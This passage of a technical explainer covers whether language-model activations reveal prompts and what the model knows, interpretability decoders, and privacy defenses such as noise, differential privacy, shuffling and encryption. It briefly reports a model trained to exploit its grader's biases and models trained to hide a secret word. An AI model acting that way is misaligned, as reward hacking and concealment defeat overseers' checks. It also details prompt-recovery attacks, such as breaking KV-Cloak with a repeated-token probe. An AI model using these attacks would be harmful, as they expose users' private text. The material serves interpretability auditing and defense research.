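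Stability also limits which distinctions the model itself can use. If the later layers stretch distances by at most a factor of L, two activations ε apart lead to outputs at most Lε apart. For Llama-3.1-8B, the closest first-layer states in Nikolaou and colleagues' search were 0.001 apart, so if the later layers stretched distances at most 100-fold, the outputs for that pair could differ by at most 0.1. The closest final-layer states were 0.62 apart, so later layers may well amplify such small differences, although the closest pair need not be the same in both layers. Von Strauss found that rounding activations to 4 bits markedly reduced the estimated lower Lipschitz bound, so rounding can make a distinction harder to use without erasing it.

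### Turning activations into sentences

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) insert the activations into the oracle's hidden states at placeholder tokens, which are followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"

An oracle's correct answer may reveal nothing about the model under study. Since hidden states identify the text, the oracle may reconstruct the prompt and answer from it as any reader could, which is called *text inversion*. When the activation doesn't determine the answer, the oracle may supply one from its own knowledge, as image decoders supply plausible details.

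In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two decoding methods on six kinds of questions, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama-3.1-8B, a trained decoder averaged 64 percent, and so did the ordinary model when given the prompt's text instead of the activations. With Ministral-8B, the decoder scored 61 percent and the text-only model 68. Patchscopes, a method that inserts activations without training a decoder, did worse on both models. Scores on these questions therefore can't show that a decoder reads anything beyond the prompt.

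A better test uses questions about facts that the target model has learned but the prompt doesn't contain. Li and colleagues trained target models on biographies of invented people. In versions that also used invented countries, foods and games, both decoding methods scored zero on all six attributes. Another version used real attributes but shuffled them so they no longer fit the stereotypes associated with each name. The decoders' answers matched those stereotypes better than the facts the target model had learned.

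Li and colleagues then reversed the test by training the decoder, but not the target, on the invented facts. The decoder answered 12 to 45 percent of questions correctly, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so some correct answers may have been lucky guesses. But the target had never encountered the invented foods or games, so even the guesses must have come from the decoder.

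The zero scores are harder to interpret because a decoder that was never trained on an invented word may be unable to produce it, even if the activation contains relevant information. Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test with real foods and sports, shuffled among invented people. Their oracles had not been trained on activations from any model that had learned these facts, and the prompts gave only a name. The oracles answered about 14 percent of questions correctly for open models and 35 percent for Claude Haiku 3.5. An untrained decoder scored about 5 percent on the open models. For models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it, an oracle identified the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that reads activations. Activations can therefore reveal facts that come from the model's weights rather than the prompt, but most of the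 oracles' answers on these tests were wrong.

### How to tell a reading from a guess

Activation oracles usually answer even when they have little evidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that their answers don't indicate how certain the oracle is, and cites a study in which about half the free-text answers were too generic to check.

Asking an oracle the same question repeatedly can improve accuracy. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, asked for the secret word ten times and kept the answer only if at least eight samples agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6 to 94.3 percent, but only 19.4 percent of cases still had an answer. Requiring agreement filters out random guesses but not a bias that all the samples share. For example, an oracle that describes every nurse as a woman may give the same wrong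 answer about a male nurse ten times.

Bauer and colleagues also changed the training data to address text inversion. They split a model's written reasoning in two and had another language model write questions about the second part. The questions had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. Of the changes they tried, this improved their benchmark score the most.

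A wrong answer doesn't show that the information is missing, either. On one test for flattery, an oracle was right only 50 percent of the time because it nearly always answered "No". But if we pick at random one case where "Yes" is correct and one where "No" is correct, the oracle gives "Yes" a higher probability in the first case 83 percent of the time.

### Descriptions that can be turned back into activations

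Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) check descriptions differently in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model describes an activation in words, and a second reconstructs the activation from those words alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. They measure accuracy as the share of variance explained, which is 0 for always predicting the average activation and 1 for a perfect copy. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

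The descriptions still contain many false statements. For example, a text about Korean historical records led to a description that named a source the text never mentioned. For Claude Opus 4.6, 64 percent of statements about a text's theme were correct, but only 28 percent of those about people or other entities and 24 percent of those about details. Statements that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true.

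Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B whose training began with deliberately false descriptions. The finished autoencoder explained 68 percent of the variance, compared with 70 percent for one trained normally, although 99.3 percent of its statements were false. Even with normal training, the share of true statements fell from 21 to 7.6 percent during the stage that rewards reconstruction. The false descriptions usually quoted the text's last word correctly, and that may account for most of the reconstruction, since an autoencoder trained only on descriptions of the end of the text explained 67 percent of the variance.

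Editing a description of an activation can test whether it captures something the model uses. Before Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version of the description, and added the difference between the two to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

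That edit might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. In another test, the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model choose odd numbers more often, and had a larger effect than a random change to the activation. This is stronger evidence because the edit didn't name the desired answer.

Shared knowledge can still make the source of a statement unclear. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested their method on a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit biases that an invented Oxford study attributed to the system grading it. The autoencoder sometimes named the study, although its own training texts never did. But the autoencoder had started as a copy of the suspect model, so the name could have come from the copy's weights rather than the activation. An auditor can use either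 source to find out what the suspect model learned, but a claim about one particular activation requires knowing which source the name came from. Karvonen and colleagues' tests avoid this problem because their oracles had never learned the facts in question.

### Checking a claim about what a model represents

1. Decide whether the claim is that an activation determines a property, that a simple decoder can read it, or that the model uses it. Uniqueness supports only the claim that the activation determines it.
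2. Give the same decoder the prompt's text without the activation. If it does equally well, its answer isn't evidence of anything beyond the text.
3. Repeat the test with random labels, with an untrained network and with activations from a different prompt. Use new words and names for the final test.
4. Find other inputs that fit the activation within the expected error, and keep only the parts of the explanation that are true of all of them.
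5. Change the property in the activation and check whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. Compare the effect with that of a random change of the same size.

Suppose a decoder is used to find out what a chatbot has inferred about its user, and it outputs "doctor" for a prompt that mentions "my patients". A model given only the text would probably produce the same answer, so the output adds little. If the decoder still outputs "doctor" when given activations from a lawyer's prompt, it is guessing. If it outputs "lawyer", it is using information from the activations, though perhaps only the prompt's words. To test whether the chatbot uses this information, one could change "doctor" to "lawyer" in the activations and see whether the chatbot stops explaining drug doses in technical terms.

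## Protecting stored or transmitted activations

A defender can make several inputs share an activation, so that nobody can tell which of them the model received. A defender can also make recovery unstable, so that noise moves the recovered input far from the true one. Both methods change the activation, which can make it less useful to the server that processes it. Encryption instead leaves the activation intact and limits who can read it.

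### Why a collision may protect nothing

Suppose a stored activation could have come from exactly two medical notes, one listing HIV and asthma and the other HIV and eczema. The model isn't injective, but anyone who works out what both notes say learns that the patient has HIV.

Now suppose the two notes differ only in the year of birth, 1985 or 1895. An attacker will pick 1985, because nobody born in 1895 is still alive. If two inputs always produce the same activation, seeing that activation doesn't change their relative probabilities, so an input that was 99 times as likely as the other beforehand is still 99 times as likely.

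An activation hides a fact only if the inputs that could have produced it differ on that fact, in roughly the proportions an attacker would have expected without seeing the activation. This is impossible when the task reveals the fact. For example, if a server can accurately predict a diagnosis from an activation, its operator can too.

### How much noise it takes

Suppose an attacker has narrowed a prompt down to two candidates. Their hidden states have 4,096 numbers each and are 0.4 apart. The defender adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each number, so the noise vector has a length of about 0.01 × √4,096 = 0.64. SipIt's guarantee no longer applies, because it covers only errors smaller than half the distance between the two states, which is 0.2 here.

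The attacker can still tell the candidates apart. Only the part of the noise along the line between the two states can bring the observed state closer to the wrong one, because the rest adds equally to its squared distance from both. The part along the line is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.01, and it would have to exceed 0.2, or 20 standard deviations, for the attacker to confuse the two states. The probability of this is Q(20), or about 3 × 10⁻⁸⁹, where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z.

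To raise that chance to 10 percent, the defender needs a standard deviation of 0.2/1.28 = 0.156, because Q(1.28) is about 0.1. The noise vector then has a length of about 10, which is 25 times the distance between the states.

This much noise fails if the defender releases the same state repeatedly with fresh noise each time. An attacker who averages four copies halves the noise's standard deviation, which reduces the chance of confusing the two prompts to Q(2.56), or 0.5 percent. The defender can avoid this by reusing one noisy copy. States from other layers or later positions can also help the attacker, because they often differ between the two prompts.

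### Bounds from Fisher information

When inputs vary continuously, as pixel values do, a defender can bound an attack's error without specifying the attack. *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information* (Maeng, Guo and colleagues, 2023) considers a smooth encoder whose output receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The *Fisher information matrix* of the noisy output is JᵀJ/σ², where J is the encoder's Jacobian. The matrix is large when small changes to the input cause changes in the activation that are large relative to the noise.

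The Cramér–Rao bound implies that for an input of d numbers, the mean squared error per number is at least d divided by the trace of this matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries). The bound applies to *unbiased* attacks, whose reconstructions average to the true input over many draws of the noise.

Suppose a device sends 2x plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The Fisher information is 2² = 4, so an unbiased attack has a mean squared error of at least 0.25. But if the attacker knows that x has a variance of only 0.0025, always guessing the average of x gives an error of 0.0025, a hundredth of the bound. The bound doesn't apply because this guess is biased. Most real attacks also use some prior knowledge, so they are biased too and the bound doesn't limit them.

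Maeng and colleagues therefore use the van Trees inequality, which includes the prior:

average squared error per number ≥ d / (average trace of the Fisher information + trace of S).

The matrix S measures how sharply the data distribution is concentrated. If x in the example is Gaussian, S is 1/0.0025 = 400 and the bound is 1/404, or 0.00248, just below the error from guessing. The bound holds for every attacker, even one who knows the encoder and the data distribution and has unlimited computing power. But it limits only the average error over inputs, so an attack may recover some inputs much more accurately.

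Nobody has a formula for S for photographs, so Maeng and colleagues estimated it with a neural network, after adding noise to the images to stabilize the estimate. No attack beat the bound on small color photographs when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.25, but one did when it was 0.01. If the estimate of S understates the attacker's prior knowledge, the bound is too optimistic.

The bound can also be far too low if the encoder preserves some directions much better than others. *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding* (Hwang, Li and Maeng, 2026) replaces d divided by the trace with the trace of the inverse matrix divided by d. Suppose an input has two numbers, with Fisher information 100 for one and 1 for the other. Ignoring the prior, the older formula gives 2/101 ≈ 0.02, and the new one gives ½(1/100 + 1/1) = 0.505. Almost all the error comes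 from the poorly preserved number, which the older formula obscures by adding the two information values first.

Hwang and colleagues also cover noiseless encoders that always discard the same directions. Reducing the dimension this way protects only information that can't be predicted from what the encoder keeps. Suppose an encoder keeps the first of two Gaussian pixels, each with variance 1, and drops the second. The bound is ½ per pixel if the pixels are independent, but it falls to 0.01 if their correlation is 0.99, because the first pixel then nearly determines the second.

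In practice, Hwang and colleagues also count a direction as discarded if its eigenvalue is below a ten-thousandth of the largest. This gives a higher bound, and no attack they tried beat it. But the proof no longer applies, because the encoder has shrunk such a direction only about 100-fold relative to the strongest, and someone with the exact activation can scale it back up.

A large numerical error doesn't guarantee privacy either. Under moderate noise, Maeng and colleagues' attack on a film review still recovered "charming" and "often affecting journey", which is enough to reveal the reviewer's opinion. Conversely, Hwang and colleagues point out that white squiggles on a black background have a fairly low error as reconstructions of handwritten digits, even if they don't show which digit was written. They derived a similar bound for a measure of perceptual similarity, but it was much looser.

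### Differential privacy

A randomized encoder is ε-*differentially private* if, for any two allowed inputs x and y and any set of outputs, the probability of that set given x is at most e^ε times its probability given y. Many versions also add a small probability δ to this bound. Without δ, observing the output changes the odds between two inputs by at most a factor of e^ε, regardless of the attacker's prior knowledge or computing power. With ε = 1, an attacker who thinks one of two possible inputs has a 1 percent chance of being the true one can raise that estimate to at most 2.7 percent. An attacker who was already 99 percent sure stays about as sure, because the guarantee limits only what the attacker learns from the activation.

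The same limit applies to the server. If two equally common inputs need different answers, no method can tell them apart more than e/(1 + e) = 73 percent of the time at ε = 1. Training a model with differential privacy can hide each record among many others, but an activation comes from just one input. Hwang and colleagues cite a proof by Carlini and colleagues that this kind of encoding can't provide both strong indistinguishability and usefulness.

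Maeng and colleagues compared the two approaches on an image classifier, adding enough noise in each case to guarantee the same minimum error for unbiased attackers.

| Guaranteed mean squared error | Accuracy, noise set by Fisher information | Accuracy, differential privacy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 93.1% | 64.6% |
| 0.0001 | 93.1% | 56.7% |
| 0.001 | 92.5% | 46.5% |
| 0.01 | 87.5% | 33.0% |

The comparison does not account for differential privacy's stronger guarantee, which covers biased attackers and every pair of inputs, but it does show how demanding that guarantee is. A weaker version, metric differential privacy, makes only inputs within a chosen distance of each other hard to tell apart. Both groups of researchers object that such a distance is hard to interpret for images.

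### What noise, compression and rounding cost

Adding noise to an already trained network can destroy its accuracy. Maeng and colleagues split an image classifier after its first layer and added enough noise for an unbiased bound of 10. Accuracy fell from 92.7 to 10.7 percent, about the same as guessing among ten classes. They then narrowed the last layer on the user's device and trained the network with similar noise and an objective that favored activations that stand out from the noise. This raised accuracy to 74.4 percent, or 91.4 percent with a split after the fourth block. Splitting later requires less noise for the same bound, but the device must do more of the computation.

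For a model that classifies film reviews, accuracy fell from 91.0 to 82.8 percent with an early split. The bound of 10 is weaker than it sounds, because an attacker with a prior can get an error far below 10. If the inputs have a variance of 1, for example, always guessing the average gives an error of 1.

Compressing activations can have little effect on accuracy when the task needs few details. In Perera and colleagues' image experiment, heavy compression reduced classification accuracy by only 0.8 points. But deleting some of an activation's numbers doesn't always remove information about the input. Fan and colleagues set half of each hidden state to zero and still recovered 98.9 percent of tokens from an early layer.

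Learned noise can preserve more accuracy than random noise. *TextCrafter* (Tang, Jiang and Niu, 2025) trains a network to add a perturbation of fixed length to each text embedding. The training rewards small changes, closeness to the average of a group of embeddings, and a low score from a classifier that detects personal information. Vec2Text exactly recovered 32 to 84 percent of the texts from unprotected embeddings, depending on the dataset, and almost none from embeddings protected with TextCrafter.

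With Tang and colleagues' defense, accuracy on the four classification tasks fell from between 86 and 98.5 percent to between 74.5 and 79 percent. Accuracy was 63 to 73 percent with Gaussian noise that blocked Vec2Text about as well, and 52.5 to 63 percent with differential privacy at ε = 4. The defense beat Gaussian noise by more than 10 points on three of the tasks and by 6 points on film reviews, although Tang and colleagues describe its advantage over the alternatives as more than 10 points.

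TextCrafter assumes that the attacker doesn't know about the defence, and it reports no attack trained on protected embeddings. An attacker who can submit texts and see the protected vectors could collect the data to train one. TextCrafter's formal guarantees fix the length of the perturbation and limit how low the training reward can fall, but they don't bound how much text an attacker can reconstruct.

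Rounding can protect much less than noise, because an attacker can round every candidate state the same way and look for an exact match. Suppose the two states 0.4 apart differ by 0.00625 in each of their 4,096 numbers, and the defender rounds to multiples of 0.54. The rounding errors have a standard deviation of 0.156, the same as the noise that caused the states to be mistaken for each other 10 percent of the time. Each number has a 1.2 percent chance of rounding differently for the two states, so about 47 numbers differ on average. If the numbers fall independently between the rounding levels, the chance that both states round to the same 4,096 numbers is about 2 × 10⁻²¹.

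### Secret shuffles and rotations

Shuffling the numbers in an activation needn't reduce accuracy, because the defender can undo the shuffle or shuffle the weights to match. *PermLLM* (2024), a scheme for private inference, notes that the attention scores alone have more than 2¹¹⁷ possible orders. Thomas and colleagues got around this by sorting, as described earlier. In *PermLLM*, however, the shuffled numbers go to the user, not the model's provider, so the attack threatens the prompt only if someone else receives them.

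STIP and Centaur, two similar schemes, also rely on a statistical argument. A theorem shows that, on average, a randomly transformed and shuffled vector depends less on the original than a single random weighted sum of the original's entries does. Their designers concluded that shuffled states reveal less than one number would. Thomas and colleagues reply that one number can reveal a great deal, because a random weighted sum usually gives different vectors different values, as a + θb did for pairs of digits.

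*CENTAUR* (2024) tested its scheme against existing attacks that had no way of dealing with shuffled data. These attacks produced only garbled text from it, which made the scheme seem safe, although one recovered more than 90 percent of the private text from unshuffled data. Thomas and colleagues designed an attack for shuffled states, and it recovered nearly every prompt from the kind of data that Centaur exposes. Keeping the model's table of token vectors secret doesn't help much, because many models use the same table to compute their output scores.

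KV-Cloak protects key-value caches by combining shuffling with secret rotations. It divides the cache into blocks of, for example, 16 tokens, rotates the vectors, adds a marker to one row, shuffles the rows and mixes them with a second secret transformation. It chooses a new shuffle for every block but reuses the other secrets. Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) broke KV-Cloak in *When Shuffling Fails* by submitting a prompt that repeats a single token.

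A block of three different tokens has six possible orders. If all three tokens are "dog", their first-layer value vectors are identical, and shuffling changes only the position of the marker, which leaves three versions. For a block of 16 tokens, repeating one token reduces the number of versions from about 2 × 10¹³ to 16. Subtracting one version from another cancels the repeated token and exposes the marker and the secret mixing. The attacker can then use the known vector for "dog" to recover the rotation. With these secrets, the attacker can decode other users' blocks.

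The attack needs read access to the protected cache and a probe processed under the same secrets. A probe of 2,048 tokens was long enough in all 100 trials. Across eleven models and 3,000 real prompts, the attack recovered every token in the complete blocks tested, but not the order within each block. A language model used to predict the order put 28.6 percent of tokens in the right position and reconstructed only 1 of 602 prompts exactly.

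When Yi and colleagues gave the attacker the surrounding text and 100 possible passwords, card numbers or other private values, the attacker could use the recovered tokens to pick the right one 97.5 percent of the time. An exact-match score would miss this leak and make KV-Cloak look like a successful defence. Changing KV-Cloak's secrets reduced token recovery to 0.4 percent, but a new probe restored it to 100 percent. KV-Cloak's developers confirmed the vulnerability.

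### Encryption and access control

Standard encryption avoids these weaknesses because its security doesn't depend on what the activations look like. Yi and colleagues built VeilKV, which encrypts each private part of a cache and ties it to its owner and request. In tests, the restored caches produced the same predictions as unprotected ones, and the system rejected all 493,640 altered or mismatched caches.

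Protecting a cache adds delay. For Llama-3.1-8B, VeilKV took 103 to 555 milliseconds to protect a cache and 37 to 494 to restore it, depending on the prompt's length. KV-Cloak took about 32 milliseconds to protect a cache and 51 to restore it. Much of the difference is because VeilKV moves data from the graphics processor to the main processor to encrypt it.

Encryption protects stored or transmitted activations from people without the key, but a server normally has to decrypt them before it can compute with them. Several parties can hide them from the server's operator too by computing jointly on encrypted or divided data. Thomas and colleagues describe such methods as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. Their faster alternative, Cascade, divides the tokens among several parties. Thomas and colleagues report that it resists their attack and earlier ones, but this protection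 would end if the parties pooled their shares.

| Defence | Measured cost | Attacker who knew the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Noise with retraining (Maeng and colleagues) | 0.4 to 18.3 points of image accuracy at a bound of 10, depending on the split | Reconstructions grew worse with more noise |
| TextCrafter (Tang and colleagues) | 11.5 to 23 points of accuracy | Not tested |
| Shuffled hidden states | None from undoing the shuffle | Recovered at least 97.6% of prompts exactly |
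| KV-Cloak | About 32 ms to protect, 51 ms to restore | Recovered every token, but rarely the order |
| VeilKV (Yi and colleagues) | 103 to 555 ms to protect, 37 to 494 ms to restore | Needs the key |

The accuracy figures come from different tasks and levels of protection, so they don't rank the defences.

### Auditing a system

1. Write down what the attacker has. This includes the layers and positions they can see, the model's weights, the number of noisy copies, and any secrets they share with other users. It also includes whether they can submit their own inputs and what they already know about the text. Limited access may still be enough. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* describes three attacks under different constraints, which reconstructed more than 90 percent of the input in most settings.
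2. Choose the strongest attack for that access. With the weights and the states at every position, search token by token. With one embedding, train a decoder and also try every way of filling in a known form. For images, use both optimization and a trained decoder.
3. Report exact recovery, partial recovery and the number of sensitive facts recovered. Compare each with what the attacker could guess without the activation, and look at the worst cases as well as the average.
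4. Repeat the attack with full knowledge of the defence, except for its keys and random draws. Train the decoder on protected activations, average repeated copies, sort shuffled vectors, and submit unusual inputs such as a single repeated token.
5. Measure the system's accuracy and speed with exactly the same protection settings.

A failed attack doesn't prove that the system is safe, since a better one may exist and a small test can miss rare successes.

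Suppose a clinic sends a server hidden states with noise of 0.156 added to each number. The notes follow a known form, and an attacker wants to know which of 100 equally common drugs a note mentions. If every two of the 100 candidate states are 0.4 apart, choosing the candidate nearest to the received state identifies the right drug about 26 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for guessing. If the clinic sends the same note four times with fresh noise, the success rate rises to about 85 percent. An audit that only tested whether a decoder could reconstruct the whole note could miss this leak.

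### When activations are personal data in the EU

EU law defines personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model's weights aren't personal data, because training turns texts into abstract mathematical representations. Nikolaou and colleagues reply that this reasoning doesn't extend to hidden states, which encode the user's exact prompt. They conclude that systems storing or transmitting hidden states should have the same data protection obligations as systems that handle the prompts themselves.

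The EU's Court of Justice has since clarified that the answer can depend on who holds the data. Its judgment of 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB* concerned the Single Resolution Board, an EU body that had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. The Board passed the comments to a third party in pseudonymized form, without the information needed to link them to their authors.

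In EDPS v SRB, the EU Court of Justice held that personal opinions necessarily relate to the people who express them, but that pseudonymized data isn't always personal data for the recipient, according to Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025). Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data* explains that this depends on circumstances such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person. Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) notes that the organization collecting the data can't rely on the recipient's inability to identify people, because its duty to tell them who will receive their data depends on its own viewpoint at the time of collection.

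The case concerned written comments and arose under a regulation for EU institutions. A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies concept of personal data for a transfer of pseudonymised data* describes that regulation as closely modelled on the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law. If the same reasoning applies to activations, injectivity alone doesn't decide whether they are personal data. A company that stores hidden states with account names holds personal data, whether or not anyone can invert the states. A recipient who has the weights and the states at every position can probably recover the prompt, and if the prompt names someone, the states are likely to be personal data for that recipient too. They are less likely to be personal data for a recipient who has only encrypted states and no key, or whose recovered text doesn't identify anyone.

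In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding this relative approach to the GDPR's definition of personal data, so anyone assessing a system needs to check which wording is in force.
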